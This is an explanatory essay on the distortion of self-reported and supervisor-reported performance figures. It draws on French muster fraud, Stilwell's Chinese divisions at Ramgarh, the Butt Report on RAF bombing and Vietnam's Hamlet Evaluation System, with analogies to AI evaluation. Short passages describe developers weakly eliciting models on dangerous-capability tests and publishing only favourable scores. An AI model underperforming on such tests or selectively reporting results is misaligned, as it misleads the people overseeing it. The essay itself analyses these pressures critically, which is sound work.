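# Self-reported and supervisor-collected performance data: armed forces and AI systems

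## Who collects performance data, and how it goes wrong

Self-reported performance data are figures that a unit, company or system owner produces about its own performance, such as a regiment's count of its own soldiers or the score an AI company publishes for its own model. Supervisor-collected data come from someone responsible for the performer, such as a military adviser, a mentor or a headquarters, who may have a stake in the result. Both kinds of data matter most where the people who pay or decide cannot check performance themselves. Governments that finance or train foreign armies have often been in that position, because the troops serve far away and under another chain of command. Governments and the public are now in a similar position with AI models, because the company that trains a model usually publishes the first figures on it and holds most of the records.

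Self-interest, as well as distance, makes it hard to collect accurate performance data, because whoever reports a figure often gets more money, help or freedom from one answer than from another. This reporting pressure can distort figures without any conspiracy, and sometimes without any intent. How much it distorts them depends a good deal on who did the measuring.

### The performer, the supervisor and the outsider

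Whoever is being assessed usually knows the most about their own performance. A commander who calls the roll each morning knows who is present for duty (with the unit, not just assigned to it on paper), who is ill, and which trucks will start. A visitor will learn less in a day. But the commander also has the most to gain or lose from what is reported, particularly where pay depends on the number of names on the roll.

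A supervisor is somewhat independent of the unit. An adviser who has trained it for a year, for example, can compare it with other units and may get no money from its payroll. But the adviser's superiors will probably judge the adviser by the unit's progress.

Data from a supervisor can be either the adviser's own observations or a form that the unit filled in and the adviser passed on. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found both in one mission. GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2018) reported that advisers embedded with the Afghan air force and special forces could assess those forces directly, while the US Department of Defense relied on conventional units' own assessments. A mission can also shift from observing units to passing on their data as its staff shrinks. In *Assessing the Capabilities and Effectiveness*, Sopko (2016), the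 US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, told Congress that earlier advisers had observed tactical units in detail, while later ones relied almost exclusively on data from the Afghan ministries. A table under an adviser's letterhead may contain only the unit commander's numbers, so it is useful to check who last observed the soldiers directly.

Independent collection is measurement by someone who neither gains nor loses by the result. Independence depends more on that stake than on who employs the collector. An outside inspector is not independent if the unit hires him and he hopes it will hire him again. Outsiders also tend to see less. They may need permission, an escort and an appointment, and a commander who knows when they are coming can borrow men from a nearby unit for the day.

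An AI developer occupies two of these positions. It trains the model, roughly as an adviser trains a unit, so it judges its own work when it tests the model. It is also the performer when it reports to the public on its own product. The comparison with an adviser is imperfect, since a soldier can pocket an absent comrade's pay, while in AI the financial interest lies with the company rather than the model. Unlike most advisers, the developer can repeat a test as often as it likes, and it controls the harness (the software, tools, prompts and limits with which the model runs). Its figures are therefore direct observations, but they come from an interested party that chose the test conditions.

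### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a paymaster has 100 units, each with exactly 600 men. A different clerk counts each unit and makes honest mistakes. A count is typically off by 30 men, as often too high as too low, and the clerks' mistakes are independent. This is random error, and most of it cancels when the paymaster averages the counts. The typical error of an average is the typical error of one count divided by the square root of the number of counts. Here that is 30 divided by 10, so the average will typically be off by about 3 men.

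If the clerks copy the rolls perfectly but every commander pads the roll by 10 per cent with ghost soldiers, names that draw pay or rations although no such soldier serves, each unit of 600 reports 660. The average is then also 660, and adding another thousand units with the same habit would not change it. This is bias, error that leans one way and so does not cancel. Over the whole force of 60,000, the padding adds 6,000 men, compared with an error of about 300 from honest miscounts.

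The mistakes cancel out only if they are independent. If all the clerks use the same faulty form, or count their men on the same public holiday, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. Correlation measures this link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Even a weak correlation makes the average much less accurate. If the errors of every pair of units correlate at 0.1, the typical error of the paymaster's average rises from 3 men to about 10.

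Averaging also doesn't help a reader who sees only the best report. If the honest miscounts follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 counts will be about 675 on average, even though every unit has 600 men. A ministry that gives a prize to the fullest unit would therefore be rewarding a counting error.

Bias does less harm to comparisons over time, provided that it stays constant. The following cases use the same unit in two successive years.

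| Case | True strength | Padding | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decline, constant padding | 600, then 540 | 10%, then 10% | 660, then 594 |
| No change, growing padding | 600, then 600 | 10%, then 20% | 660, then 720 |
| Real decline, growing padding | 600, then 550 | 10%, then 20% | 660, then 660 |

If units pad their figures by a constant percentage, the reported level is wrong but the trend is right, because when the true figure falls by a tenth, the reported figure does too. If padding grows from 10% to 20%, a steady 600 men appears as a rise from 660 to 720, and a fall from 600 to 550 appears as a steady 660. An official who says that the figures are inflated but the trend is sound is assuming that the rate of inflation has not changed. That assumption needs its own evidence, and it is least safe just after the rewards have changed.

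### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which different observers, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error, or bias, as a problem of validity.

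The padded roll is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. Ten inspectors who read it will all write down 660, which is 10 per cent more than the number of men present. Correlation can mislead in the same way. If units of different sizes all pad their rolls by 10 per cent, reported strength correlates perfectly with true strength even though every report is wrong. Agreement between two sources is weak evidence when both drew on the same roll.

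A correct count can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. The number of men present is little evidence of whether they can shoot or whether their officers are competent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which discusses the evaluation of AI agents, sets out several tests of a measure that apply equally well to an army. Content validity is whether the measure covers everything it is supposed to capture or only the part that is easy to count. Criterion validity is whether it agrees with an external standard, for instance whether units rated highly in spring held their positions in summer. The paper also covers whether a measure correlates with related measures and does not correlate with unrelated ones. A readiness rating that rises whenever an adviser's tour nears its end would fail that last test.

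AI tests often lack evidence of this kind. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or had no definition at all, and slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. These weaknesses remain even when an honest outsider runs the test, so independence solves only part of the problem.

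### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the mid-1970s a psychologist and an economist each described what happens to a measure once someone acts on it. Donald Campbell, the psychologist, presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. His law is that the more heavily public decisions rely on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

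Campbell's best illustration of the first part is that people distrusted Chicago's voting returns but trusted its census figures, even though the returns had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. His example for the second part is a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors who were paid for raising pupils' test scores taught them the answers to items on the final test. The pupils did give those answers, but their scores no longer indicated how much they had learned, and teaching time had gone into producing them. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, and it is better grounds for warning that distortion will happen than for predicting how large it will be.

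Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote his law for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the standard wording: an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart had in mind the relation between the quantity of money and incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, he recalls that his own equation for a broad measure of money broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it, while the one for a narrower measure stayed stable. He writes that in most developed countries, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He calls the law a "jocular footnote", and he words it more strongly in the memoir, where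 the regularity "will collapse" rather than "will tend to collapse".

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. Steele imagines a country where sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births restricts ring sales, but couples marry without rings or have children unmarried. The statistical link was genuine, but it disappears because it depended on habits that the policy changed. Campbell's law is more about people under pressure and the harm they do to the work itself. Both laws apply to a roll of soldiers, where the number of names may be a fair guide to a unit's strength until money is allocated by that number.

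*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The regressional kind requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, as with the prize for the fullest unit. In the extremal kind, strong selection pushes the measure outside the range in which it used to track the goal. The wedding rings are an example of the causal kind. In the adversarial kind, other people manipulate the measure for their own ends, as when they pad a payroll.

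Many readers will know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Her version is neater than Campbell's or Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim. Campbell described a matter of degree and Goodhart, in 1975, a tendency, so in their versions a figure under pressure can become somewhat worse and still be useful.

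Supervisors also contribute to this. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unattributed blog post that reads as Goodhart's own later account, points out that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them claim success. The post is a weak source, but the mechanism is plausible and would explain why a headquarters might leave suspicious figures unchallenged.

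### Which way the figures lean

The reward determines the direction of the error, which neither law specifies. A commander who receives pay for each name on the roll has a reason to overstate the unit's strength. The same commander has a reason to understate what the unit can do if a rating of "ready" would mean losing advisers, fuel or air support. One report can do both by listing a full roll of men who supposedly cannot manage alone.

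The direction of the bias may also depend on when performance is measured. Campbell mentions rumours that some schools gave a programme's first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the second test would show a larger gain. An adviser who takes over a unit has a similar interest in a poor rating on arrival and a good one on departure.

An AI developer has reason to want high scores on programming tests, which attract customers, and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score might bring restrictions or delay a release. It can get a lower score without falsifying anything by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance, which is called weak elicitation. These motives don't prove that a particular commander or company distorted a particular figure. An auditor can use them to predict the direction of any bias, but only a comparison with a better measurement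 shows whether the figure is biased.

### Lying, selecting, copying and hoping

A lie is a figure that the reporter knows to be false, such as a payroll count that includes a dead man. It is probably the easiest distortion to prove, since someone can check the figure by counting the men present.

Selective measurement can mislead even when every entry in a report is true. A unit that passes 6 of 10 exercises but leaves three of its failures out of the report can claim a pass rate of 86 per cent instead of 60. Campbell describes police forces that, under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes, failed to record complaints or recorded them only after solving the case. He adds that outsiders could hardly check this because there was no independent record of the complaints. A developer that publishes only its model's better test results does much the same thing. To detect this, a checker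 needs a list of every test the developer ran, because the published scores will not reveal what was left out.

Clerks often copy old figures out of laziness, or because a form is due every month and they cannot visit every outpost. If a unit of 600 loses 20 men a month and the clerk repeats the old number for six months, the report still shows 600 when 480 remain, an overstatement of 25 per cent. If the unit is growing, the same habit understates its strength. Identical figures month after month also make the data look more reliable than they are, and a careless reader may conclude that the unit's strength has not changed.

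Honest optimism is harder to identify. An adviser who has spent a year with a unit sees its progress, remembers its good days and, when the steps on the rating scale are vague, gives it the benefit of the doubt. The adviser believes the resulting rating, but it is too high. The threat of punishment will probably do little to prevent this, since the adviser is unaware of doing anything wrong. A back-check, in which someone else remeasures a sample of the same units, can show that the ratings are too high, provided that the second observer has not also spent the year with them.

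## Counting soldiers and checking bombing claims, from early modern musters to 1945

Padded rolls like those in the paymaster example were a familiar problem in early modern Europe because of the way states raised troops. A king usually commissioned a captain to enlist a company, then sent him money and bread for the number of men he reported. The captain handed out the pay himself and covered many of the company's costs, so the number he reported determined how much money he had to run the company and how much he could keep. The state's main check was the muster, where an official counted the assembled men against the roll.

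### Stand-ins and inspectors in the French army

A seventeenth-century French captain could legally keep a percentage of his men's pay. The crudest fraud was to keep more, or even all of it, but unpaid companies tended to desert en masse, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site. Claiming pay for ghost soldiers, who existed only on paper, was safer because it took nothing from the real soldiers and so gave them little reason to complain.

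The captain had to fill the missing men's places on the day of the muster, so he hired *passe-volants*, stand-ins who answered to names on the roll and left after the inspection. Suppose a company has 50 names on its roll but only 40 soldiers, and an inspector comes once a month. Between musters, the captain collects 300 days' pay for the ten missing men. If he hires ten stand-ins for a day at double the normal wage, he spends 20 days' pay and keeps 280.

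Not all of this money was profit. *Social background of officers and other ranks in the French Army*, which deals mainly with the period after 1750, describes commanders who equipped their units with their own money, often waited a long time in war for the crown to repay them, and used false musters to build up funds. Seventeenth-century captains were probably in the same position, in which case some of them were dishonestly recovering a debt. Their rolls were just as inaccurate, but they probably didn't consider this theft.

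*The footmen of the king* (Wood, 2010) describes how two officials mustered two companies of veteran French infantry in September 1567 at Pignerol, a fortress city in Piedmont. One was a *commissaire*, who inspected troops for the crown, and the other held a royal commission as controller. Sending two men presumably made bribery harder, since a captain had to win over both. But stand-ins for missing soldiers could fool a headcount however many officials carried it out. To catch them, an inspector had to know the men by sight, or muster neighbouring companies at the same time so that they couldn't lend each other soldiers.

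Soldiers knew who among them was a stranger, and French royal ordinances tried to use that knowledge. They promised rewards to soldiers who denounced *passe-volants* and threatened these stand-ins with corporal punishment. The reward gave a soldier a reason to report a fraud that did him no harm, although he risked his captain's anger. The ordinances are good evidence of what worried the crown, but not of how often soldiers received the reward or stand-ins were punished.

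### How much fraud there was

Historians can say with some confidence that false musters were common. Weapons and Warfare cites complaints from two generals in 1668. The French general Luxembourg reported that he could have disciplined a few swindlers, but that he had hardly one honest officer under him. Rochefort wrote that only time would cure the problem. Luxembourg's complaint shows why penalties could fail. Officers know that a general cannot dismiss nearly all of them in the middle of a war.

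Neither man was a neutral witness, however. A general who admits that his own officers are dishonest embarrasses himself, which makes the admission more credible, but he also gains an excuse for a weak army. Neither complaint includes any figures.

Any single percentage for the share of French soldiers who were fictitious is suspect, because the usual record of a company's strength is the muster roll, which captains falsified. Even a perfect count would show only how many men on the roll were missing, and some of those had died, fallen ill or deserted. Desertion could be very fast. According to Weapons and Warfare, Luxembourg's army lost 42 cavalrymen to desertion in a single day in 1677, and the following year the Regiment de Champagne, an elite unit, lost 65 men in ten days. A roll that was exact at the start of those ten days would have overstated the regiment by 65 men at the end, without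 any fraud. A dishonest captain could also explain his fictitious soldiers as recent deserters.

It is also uncertain how independent the inspectors were. *Power and Patronage in the French Army, 1620-1659* reports that French government under Richelieu and Mazarin (1624 to 1661) depended so heavily on patronage that little survives of historians' older view of their ministries as a drive to centralise the state. That view made the *commissaires* look like agents of a government that was steadily getting its officers under control. Under patronage, an inspector and the captain he inspected might well owe their posts to the same great nobleman.

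In 1670 the crown improved matters by setting a uniform scale of pay for each arm of the service and, more unusually, paying it. Weapons and Warfare credits this with some reduction in desertion. Regular pay also gave captains less excuse to raise money through false musters, but false musters remained profitable. In 1694 Louis XIV was still telling one of his generals that the first step against desertion was to make sure the captains' behaviour gave the men no excuse for it. Ghost soldiers exist even now, and modern payers have turned to biometric payrolls to find them.

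### Chinese divisions at Ramgarh

In the Second World War, Chinese commanders commonly received a lump sum to pay their troops, so they had much the same opportunity as a French captain. *Stilwell's mission to China* (Romanus and Sunderland, 1953), part of the US Army's official history, covers what happened when someone else took control of the money in its chapter *U.S. Forces Organize and Prepare for New Tasks*.

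After the Allied defeat in Burma in the spring of 1942, about 9,000 Chinese soldiers ended up in India. On 2 July the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, put them under the American general Joseph Stilwell, who trained and re-equipped them at Ramgarh. The Indian authorities provided the soldiers' rations and the rupees for their pay. The US Army's supply service requested and received the goods, while Chinese officers kept control of discipline and administration within the units. The money and food therefore came through people who gained nothing from an inflated count of soldiers.

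Stilwell announced that his Chinese deputy, General Lo Cho-ying, would get no lump sums. In October Lo asked for 450,000 rupees anyway. The headquarters had 270,000 ready, the actual cost of paying the two divisions at Ramgarh, the 22nd and the 38th. Lo refused the smaller sum. According to *U.S. Forces Organize and Prepare for New Tasks*, he plainly thought the Americans were obstructing a legitimate payment.

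A footnote in the chapter suggests that the difference of 180,000 rupees was not the pay of ghost soldiers. In November the Chinese War Ministry asked Stilwell for the same 450,000 rupees a month, made up of 100,000 for the headquarters' office expenses and special disbursements and 350,000 to pay the two divisions and the army troops, who belonged to the headquarters. So 100,000 rupees of the difference had nothing to do with soldiers' pay, and the other 80,000 would at least partly have paid men whom the 270,000 did not cover. Lo might still have kept some of the money, especially from a vague item such as special disbursements, but the figures do not show how much.

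Lo also diverted replacements meant for the two divisions into the headquarters troops, which he regarded as his own. The headquarters was soon 4,000 men over strength, while each division was 5,000 to 6,000 short. A headcount of the whole camp would have missed this, because the extra 4,000 were real soldiers. An inspector would have had to count each unit separately to see that they were in the wrong place. Moving all of them would have filled between a third and two-fifths of the divisions' combined shortfall.

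Lo had a financial reason to keep the divisions. They belonged to two generals he did not know, and if he gave up the men, he would lose any hope of claiming their pay. Stilwell sent Lo back to China.

American control ended the lump sums, and the commander no longer handled the pay. It may also have improved the men's condition. Malnutrition, malaria and dysentery had helped to put 1,300 of them in hospital, and they recovered quickly with plenty of rice and good medical care. One would expect this if the rations reached them, but nobody can separate the effect of the food from that of the medical care. The chapter does not compare the rolls with an independent count before and after the change, so we cannot tell from it how many ghost soldiers, if any, the new system removed from the rolls.

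The evidence also comes mostly from the American side. For the quarrel over pay, the official historians relied on the headquarters' diary and a memorandum by its American chief of staff, Haydon Boatner, who worked for Stilwell. The Chinese case appears mainly in the War Ministry's letter. The sums and unit strengths are specific enough to be useful, but the account of Lo's motives is the Americans' interpretation.

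The same supply service also had to count goods. About 20,000 long tons of American aid for China lay at the port of Karachi with no inventory, while Chinese representatives in Washington were asking for more. From September 1942 the Americans took charge of these supplies and issued an itemised list whenever a cargo changed hands, so that each party could compare what had left one place with what arrived at the next. The Indian authorities were supplying American forces but told the Americans that they kept no record of the value. The Americans expected to settle accounts after the war and did not want to accept India's claims at face value, so they appraised every item themselves and made sure others knew they were doing so.

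### The Butt Report

A company commander could find out how many men he had, but British bomber crews over Germany often could not find out where their bombs had fallen. They flew at night, partly because German fighters had shot down too many bombers in daylight, and navigated over a blacked-out country. In December 1939 Air Commodore Coningham foresaw an endless struggle against "the law that we cannot see in the dark". *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, the British official history (Webster and Frankland, 1961), reports that before the war the Royal Air Force (RAF) expected an average error of no more than 300 yards by day but did not think night bombing could achieve much against precise targets.

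A crew could easily make an honest mistake. Its navigator calculated the aircraft's position, and an unexpected wind could put his calculation off by many miles. If the crew then saw fires and gunfire at about the right time, it had good reason to think it had found the target. It dropped its bombs and reported an attack, and early in the war the RAF had little evidence besides the crew's report.

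Navigators strayed north as well as south, but nearly every crew that missed its target reported hitting it. Crews that hit the target and reported a miss must have been much rarer, so the reports were biased toward what the crews and their commanders hoped for.

Headquarters could misread events too. On 14 December 1939, twelve Wellington bombers flew a daylight patrol off the German coast. Five failed to return and a sixth crashed on landing. Bomber Command's senior air staff officer thought it uncertain whether German fighters had shot down any of them, and praised the bombers' tight formation. The Germans reported that their fighters had shot down five and probably a sixth. This figure was also self-reported, and fighter pilots have an interest in claiming victories, but it fits the British losses. The British mistake, if it was one, affected the next operation. Webster and Frankland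 explain that the orders for 18 December told crews to bomb from at least 10,000 feet, on the theory that anti-aircraft fire at low level had caused the earlier losses. German fighters attacked the bombers in a cloudless sky and did great damage.

By 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras triggered by the release of the bombs. A photograph could show where an aircraft was when it bombed if cloud did not hide the ground and an analyst could match the picture to a map. That summer Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to compare these photographs with the crews' claims. The blog Combined Bomber Offensive (2015) gives the sample as 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941, though other accounts give 633 photographs. Butt finished the comparison on 18 August.

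His test was generous, since an aircraft passed if it had come within five miles of its target, an area of nearly 80 square miles. The table shows how many of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target met this standard.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr industrial area | 1 in 10 |
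| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

About one in five of all the aircraft sent out, including those that never claimed an attack, came within five miles of the target. Crews' reports of attacking the target were wrong about two times in three, and nine times in ten over the Ruhr, where much of Germany's heavy industry was. The reports were least accurate there, where accuracy mattered most and the RAF had few other ways of checking. Churchill wrote to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that it was an awful thought that "perhaps three-quarters of our bombs go astray".

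Portal objected that the weather over Germany had been very poor in June and July, that Butt had covered only a tenth of Bomber Command's flights, and that some navigators were inexperienced. The weather and the navigators are good explanations of why crews missed. Butt's own figures differed between full moon and new moon, which supports the point about visibility, and a clearer summer might have produced better results. But neither objection makes the crews' reports more reliable, because the crews had claimed these attacks in the same weather and with the same navigators.

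The small sample was a weaker objection than it sounds. If the photographs had been a random selection, the typical error from chance in the figure of one in three would have been about two percentage points. Crews on the same raid shared the weather, so their results were not independent. But even if all the photographs from each raid had agreed, leaving in effect only 100 observations, the typical error would have been about five points.

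A bigger concern would be that the aircraft with photographs differed from the rest, but they would have had to differ a great deal for two-thirds of all attacks to have come within five miles. If Butt saw a tenth of the attacks, about seven in ten of the others must have come that close, more than twice the rate among those he saw. That is hard to believe without some specific reason why the photographed crews were so much worse.

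Butt had no crews or commanders of his own to defend, but his employer, Lindemann, cared about bombing policy, and Butt depended on the RAF for every photograph. His comparison was convincing because the crews' confidence could not change what the photographs showed, and because he could compare each photograph with the claim for the same aircraft on the same night.

The senior officers had more at stake. In November 1941 Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, told Portal that he was always preaching to his men about the importance of their job, and warned that "doubt spells irresolution". He was arguing against slowing operations, but the remark helps to explain why a commander might be slow to question his crews' reports. Both Peirse and the men who risked their lives every few nights needed to believe that the raids were worthwhile.

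The RAF continued bombing. In September its staff used the damage German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. The estimate depended on crews being able to find the towns. On 13 November, after heavy losses on raids as well as Butt's findings, the Air Staff ordered Bomber Command to conserve its strength until the spring. Webster and Frankland interpret this order as formally acknowledging that the results did not justify the casualties. The government now hoped to have a decisive bombing force in 1943 instead of 1941.

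In 1942 Bomber Command improved its navigation by introducing Gee, a radio aid that helped navigators fix their position, and later by creating the Pathfinder Force, whose crews flew ahead to find and mark targets. It also gained an operational research section to study its methods scientifically. The Royal Air Force's history of operational research lists improving night bombing among the problems studied.

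The RAF also turned to attacking whole cities, which were harder to miss than particular factories. Butt's report was only one reason for the change. *Toward the Offensive* records that Peirse already had orders, dated 9 July 1941, to aim at the German transport system and civilian morale, more than five weeks before Butt finished his report.

The improvement was slow. Between 5 and 18 April 1942, Bomber Command made a total of eight raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen. According to the Canadian official history, the results were as bad as before, and the photographs rarely showed the target.

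## American advisers' ratings in Vietnam, 1967 to 1973

American officials wanted to measure pacification, their term for protecting the rural population from the communist Viet Cong insurgents and winning its support for the South Vietnamese government. Butt had been able to check bomber crews' claims against photographs, but no photograph could show whether the government controlled a village. In the early 1960s, American officials relied mainly on figures from the South Vietnamese officials responsible for pacification.

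*The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972) describes how President Ngo Dinh Diem and his brother put province chiefs under great pressure to report progress in 1962 and 1963, especially in building fortified settlements called strategic hamlets. American advisers in the provinces took much of their information from those chiefs, so their own reports were also too optimistic. In December 1963, a month after Diem died in a coup, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told President Johnson that the countryside had probably been deteriorating since July, and that Washington had not realised how far because it depended too much on distorted Vietnamese reporting. John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), concluded that province and district chiefs had felt obliged to "create statistics" that would please the central government.

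The statistics still had some use. Shortly before the coup, State Department analysts used the official figures to argue that the war was going badly, while the American commander in Saigon was reporting steady gains. The analysts warned that they could not vouch for the figures but thought they were a guide to trends, which is reasonable if the bias stays roughly constant.

In 1964 the Americans introduced a system in which advisers reported how far the government controlled each area. An American official in Quang Nam province described one of its weaknesses. When the South Vietnamese army moved a regiment into a district for a few weeks, attacks there would fall and officials would mark the district as more secure. The attacks resumed when the regiment left. The officials' counts were correct, but they reflected the regiment's presence more than lasting government control.

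### How a hamlet got its grade

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to devise something better. The first design required advisers to answer 191 yes-or-no questions for every hamlet where the government had some control. (A hamlet is a small settlement, and a Vietnamese village consists of several.) American staff in Saigon thought advisers could not manage this, so they shortened the form. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in January 1967.

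South Vietnam had roughly 250 districts, averaging about 50 hamlets each. Every month the American district adviser rated each hamlet on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defences, and nine concerned development, including schools, health care and local administration. For each indicator, the adviser chose the closest description on a scale from A (best) to E (worst). On military incidents, for example, an E meant armed Viet Cong were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day, and an A meant there had been no incidents in or near the village that month. The adviser also answered 14 multiple-choice questions about problems such as corruption and refugees. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got the label "VC" and no detailed rating.

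American staff at province headquarters reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon. A computer there converted the letters into numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, took a simple average of the 18 numbers and converted the result back into a letter.

Because every indicator had the same weight, good schools could make up for poor security in a hamlet's overall grade. Suppose a hamlet has frequent sniping on its roads and Viet Cong activity at night, so an adviser gives it a D on all nine security indicators. If it gets a B on all nine development indicators, its overall grade is a C. Cooper and colleagues report that officials counted large numbers of C hamlets as relatively secure when they often were not.

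### The reliability study of 1968

The US command wanted someone other than the managers of the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to test it. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, organised the work and hired a private research firm, the Simulmatics Corporation. Pool, Fowler and colleagues published the results in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* in May 1968. They had no part in running the HES, but they worked for the army under the concept team's direction.

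From August 1967, American officers and civilian analysts questioned advisers in 40 districts, about 18 per cent of those that had advisers, and promised them anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 citizens and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. They could not safely visit any hamlets in the two least controlled categories, E and VC. More than four-fifths of the hamlets they did visit were rated B or C.

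The analysts then graded the interviews using the advisers' criteria. They derived one rating of each hamlet from the villagers' answers and another from the chief's, where the students had interviewed the chief. For a third rating, they used their own judgement to pick a grade for each indicator within the range of the villagers' and chief's grades. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the advisers'.

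| Source of the other rating | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | .07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

The citizens did not know enough for Pool and colleagues to compare security and development separately. The citizens' overall correlation of .07 is practically zero, since two unrelated sets of ratings for 106 hamlets would typically produce a correlation of about .10, positive or negative, by chance. The security correlation of .53 is much higher. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is 28 per cent for security and 2 per cent for the analysts' and advisers' ratings of development.

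Pool and colleagues also counted how often two ratings of a hamlet were within one letter grade of each other. Advisers and citizens agreed by this standard in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, which sounds respectable. But if two people give nothing but Bs and Cs, they will always be within one grade, even if they choose by tossing a coin. The study therefore calculated how much agreement would result if each group gave its usual mix of grades without regard to the particular hamlet. The answer was 66.8 per cent. The actual ratings agreed in 73 of the 106 hamlets, compared with about 71 by chance. (Another table in the study gives the same split of 106 hamlets as the comparison with the analysts, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

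Advisers rated 31 hamlets more than one grade higher than the other source did, and only two hamlets more than one grade lower.

### Was the system "basically sound"?

Pool and colleagues concluded that the HES was "basically sound as a reporting device" for the whole country and for areas down to the district, because a substantial number of the hamlet ratings came within one grade of each other. This is weak evidence, since by their own calculation of chance agreement, ratings that ignored the hamlets altogether would have agreed that closely almost as often.

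Their better argument was that the interviews were unreliable too. Five or six villagers talking to a stranger might know little or say little, and their errors would lower the correlation however good the adviser was. Suppose the interview ratings correlated at .7 with the true state of the hamlets, and their errors were unrelated to the advisers' errors. A measured correlation of .53 would then imply that the advisers' ratings correlated with the truth at about .76, which is good, but the citizens' .07 would still imply only .10. The narrow range of grades probably lowered the correlations as well. The sample contained none of the worst hamlets, where the Viet Cong lived, and most observers can tell those from a firmly held town.

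The errors, however, were probably not independent. Nearly half of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source for their ratings, so an adviser and an interviewer may have been repeating what the same chief had told them. The analysts' security ratings add little independent support, because they came from the same interviews and the citizens had little to say about security. The American teams had also read the current HES ratings for the provinces before visiting them, which might have influenced the analysts' grades.

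Advisers' ratings agreed with other sources more closely on some indicators than on others. Their ratings of military incidents had a correlation of .38 with the citizens' answers, .51 with the chiefs' and .54 with the analysts'. The correlation with the citizens is perhaps the most convincing, since ordinary villagers were less likely to be the adviser's informants. Ratings of education also agreed fairly well, probably because an adviser can count classrooms and pupils. Ratings of the quality of local government had zero correlation with the citizens' answers. Ratings of misconduct by American and South Vietnamese forces had slightly negative correlations with all three sources, so they were close to useless on a subject that mattered a great deal to the villagers.

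District figures should be more dependable, since each averages many hamlets. In 20 of the 28 districts, the adviser's average was within one grade of the analysts'. It was more than one grade too high in seven districts and more than one grade too low in one. Pool and colleagues did not say how many districts would have agreed by chance. The advisers were still optimistic in these averages, but mostly about development. On security, they were no more optimistic than the other sources and perhaps slightly less.

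Advisers were also more optimistic about larger hamlets. They graded hamlets more than one letter higher than the analysts did in 5 of 24 hamlets with fewer than 1,000 people, and in 11 of 27 with at least 2,500. The national share of people living in hamlets rated good would therefore tend to be more inflated than the share of hamlets rated good.

The study described the HES as a reasonably reliable way to estimate security *trends*, which assumes that any error in the level stayed constant. But the interviewers rated each hamlet only once, so the study could not test whether the two sets of ratings rose and fell together. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the security ratings could distinguish better hamlets from worse ones within the range from A to D. It does not show that the overall grades or the development ratings were sound.

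Pool and colleagues said they were testing reliability rather than validity, because they had no absolute standard of pacification. They acknowledged that the advisers might have been right about development and everyone else wrong. To find out, they recommended five or six detailed case studies of hamlets and their advisers.

### Where advisers got their information

Much of what the advisers knew came from Vietnamese officials, although the HES was supposed to replace Vietnamese reports with American judgement. In 70 per cent of the 40 districts, advisers said that Vietnamese sources were the only ones available apart from themselves. Thirty of the 40 named the district chief, the official they were there to advise, as a source. He had an obvious interest in how his district looked. An adviser who wrote down the chief's answer was recording self-reported data, even though it looked like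 supervisor-collected data.

Ninety per cent of advisers also used their own knowledge of the district, and in half of the districts advisers said that they used Vietnamese information mainly to check American information, including what they had seen themselves. But their own knowledge depended on visiting the hamlets. Of 39 advisers, 16 visited at least 80 per cent of their hamlets in a month and 13 visited fewer than 60 per cent. Of the 11 advisers who considered their districts insecure, 7 visited fewer than 60 per cent. Advisers therefore saw less for themselves in insecure districts, where accurate security ratings mattered most, much as the British crews' reports had been worst over the Ruhr.

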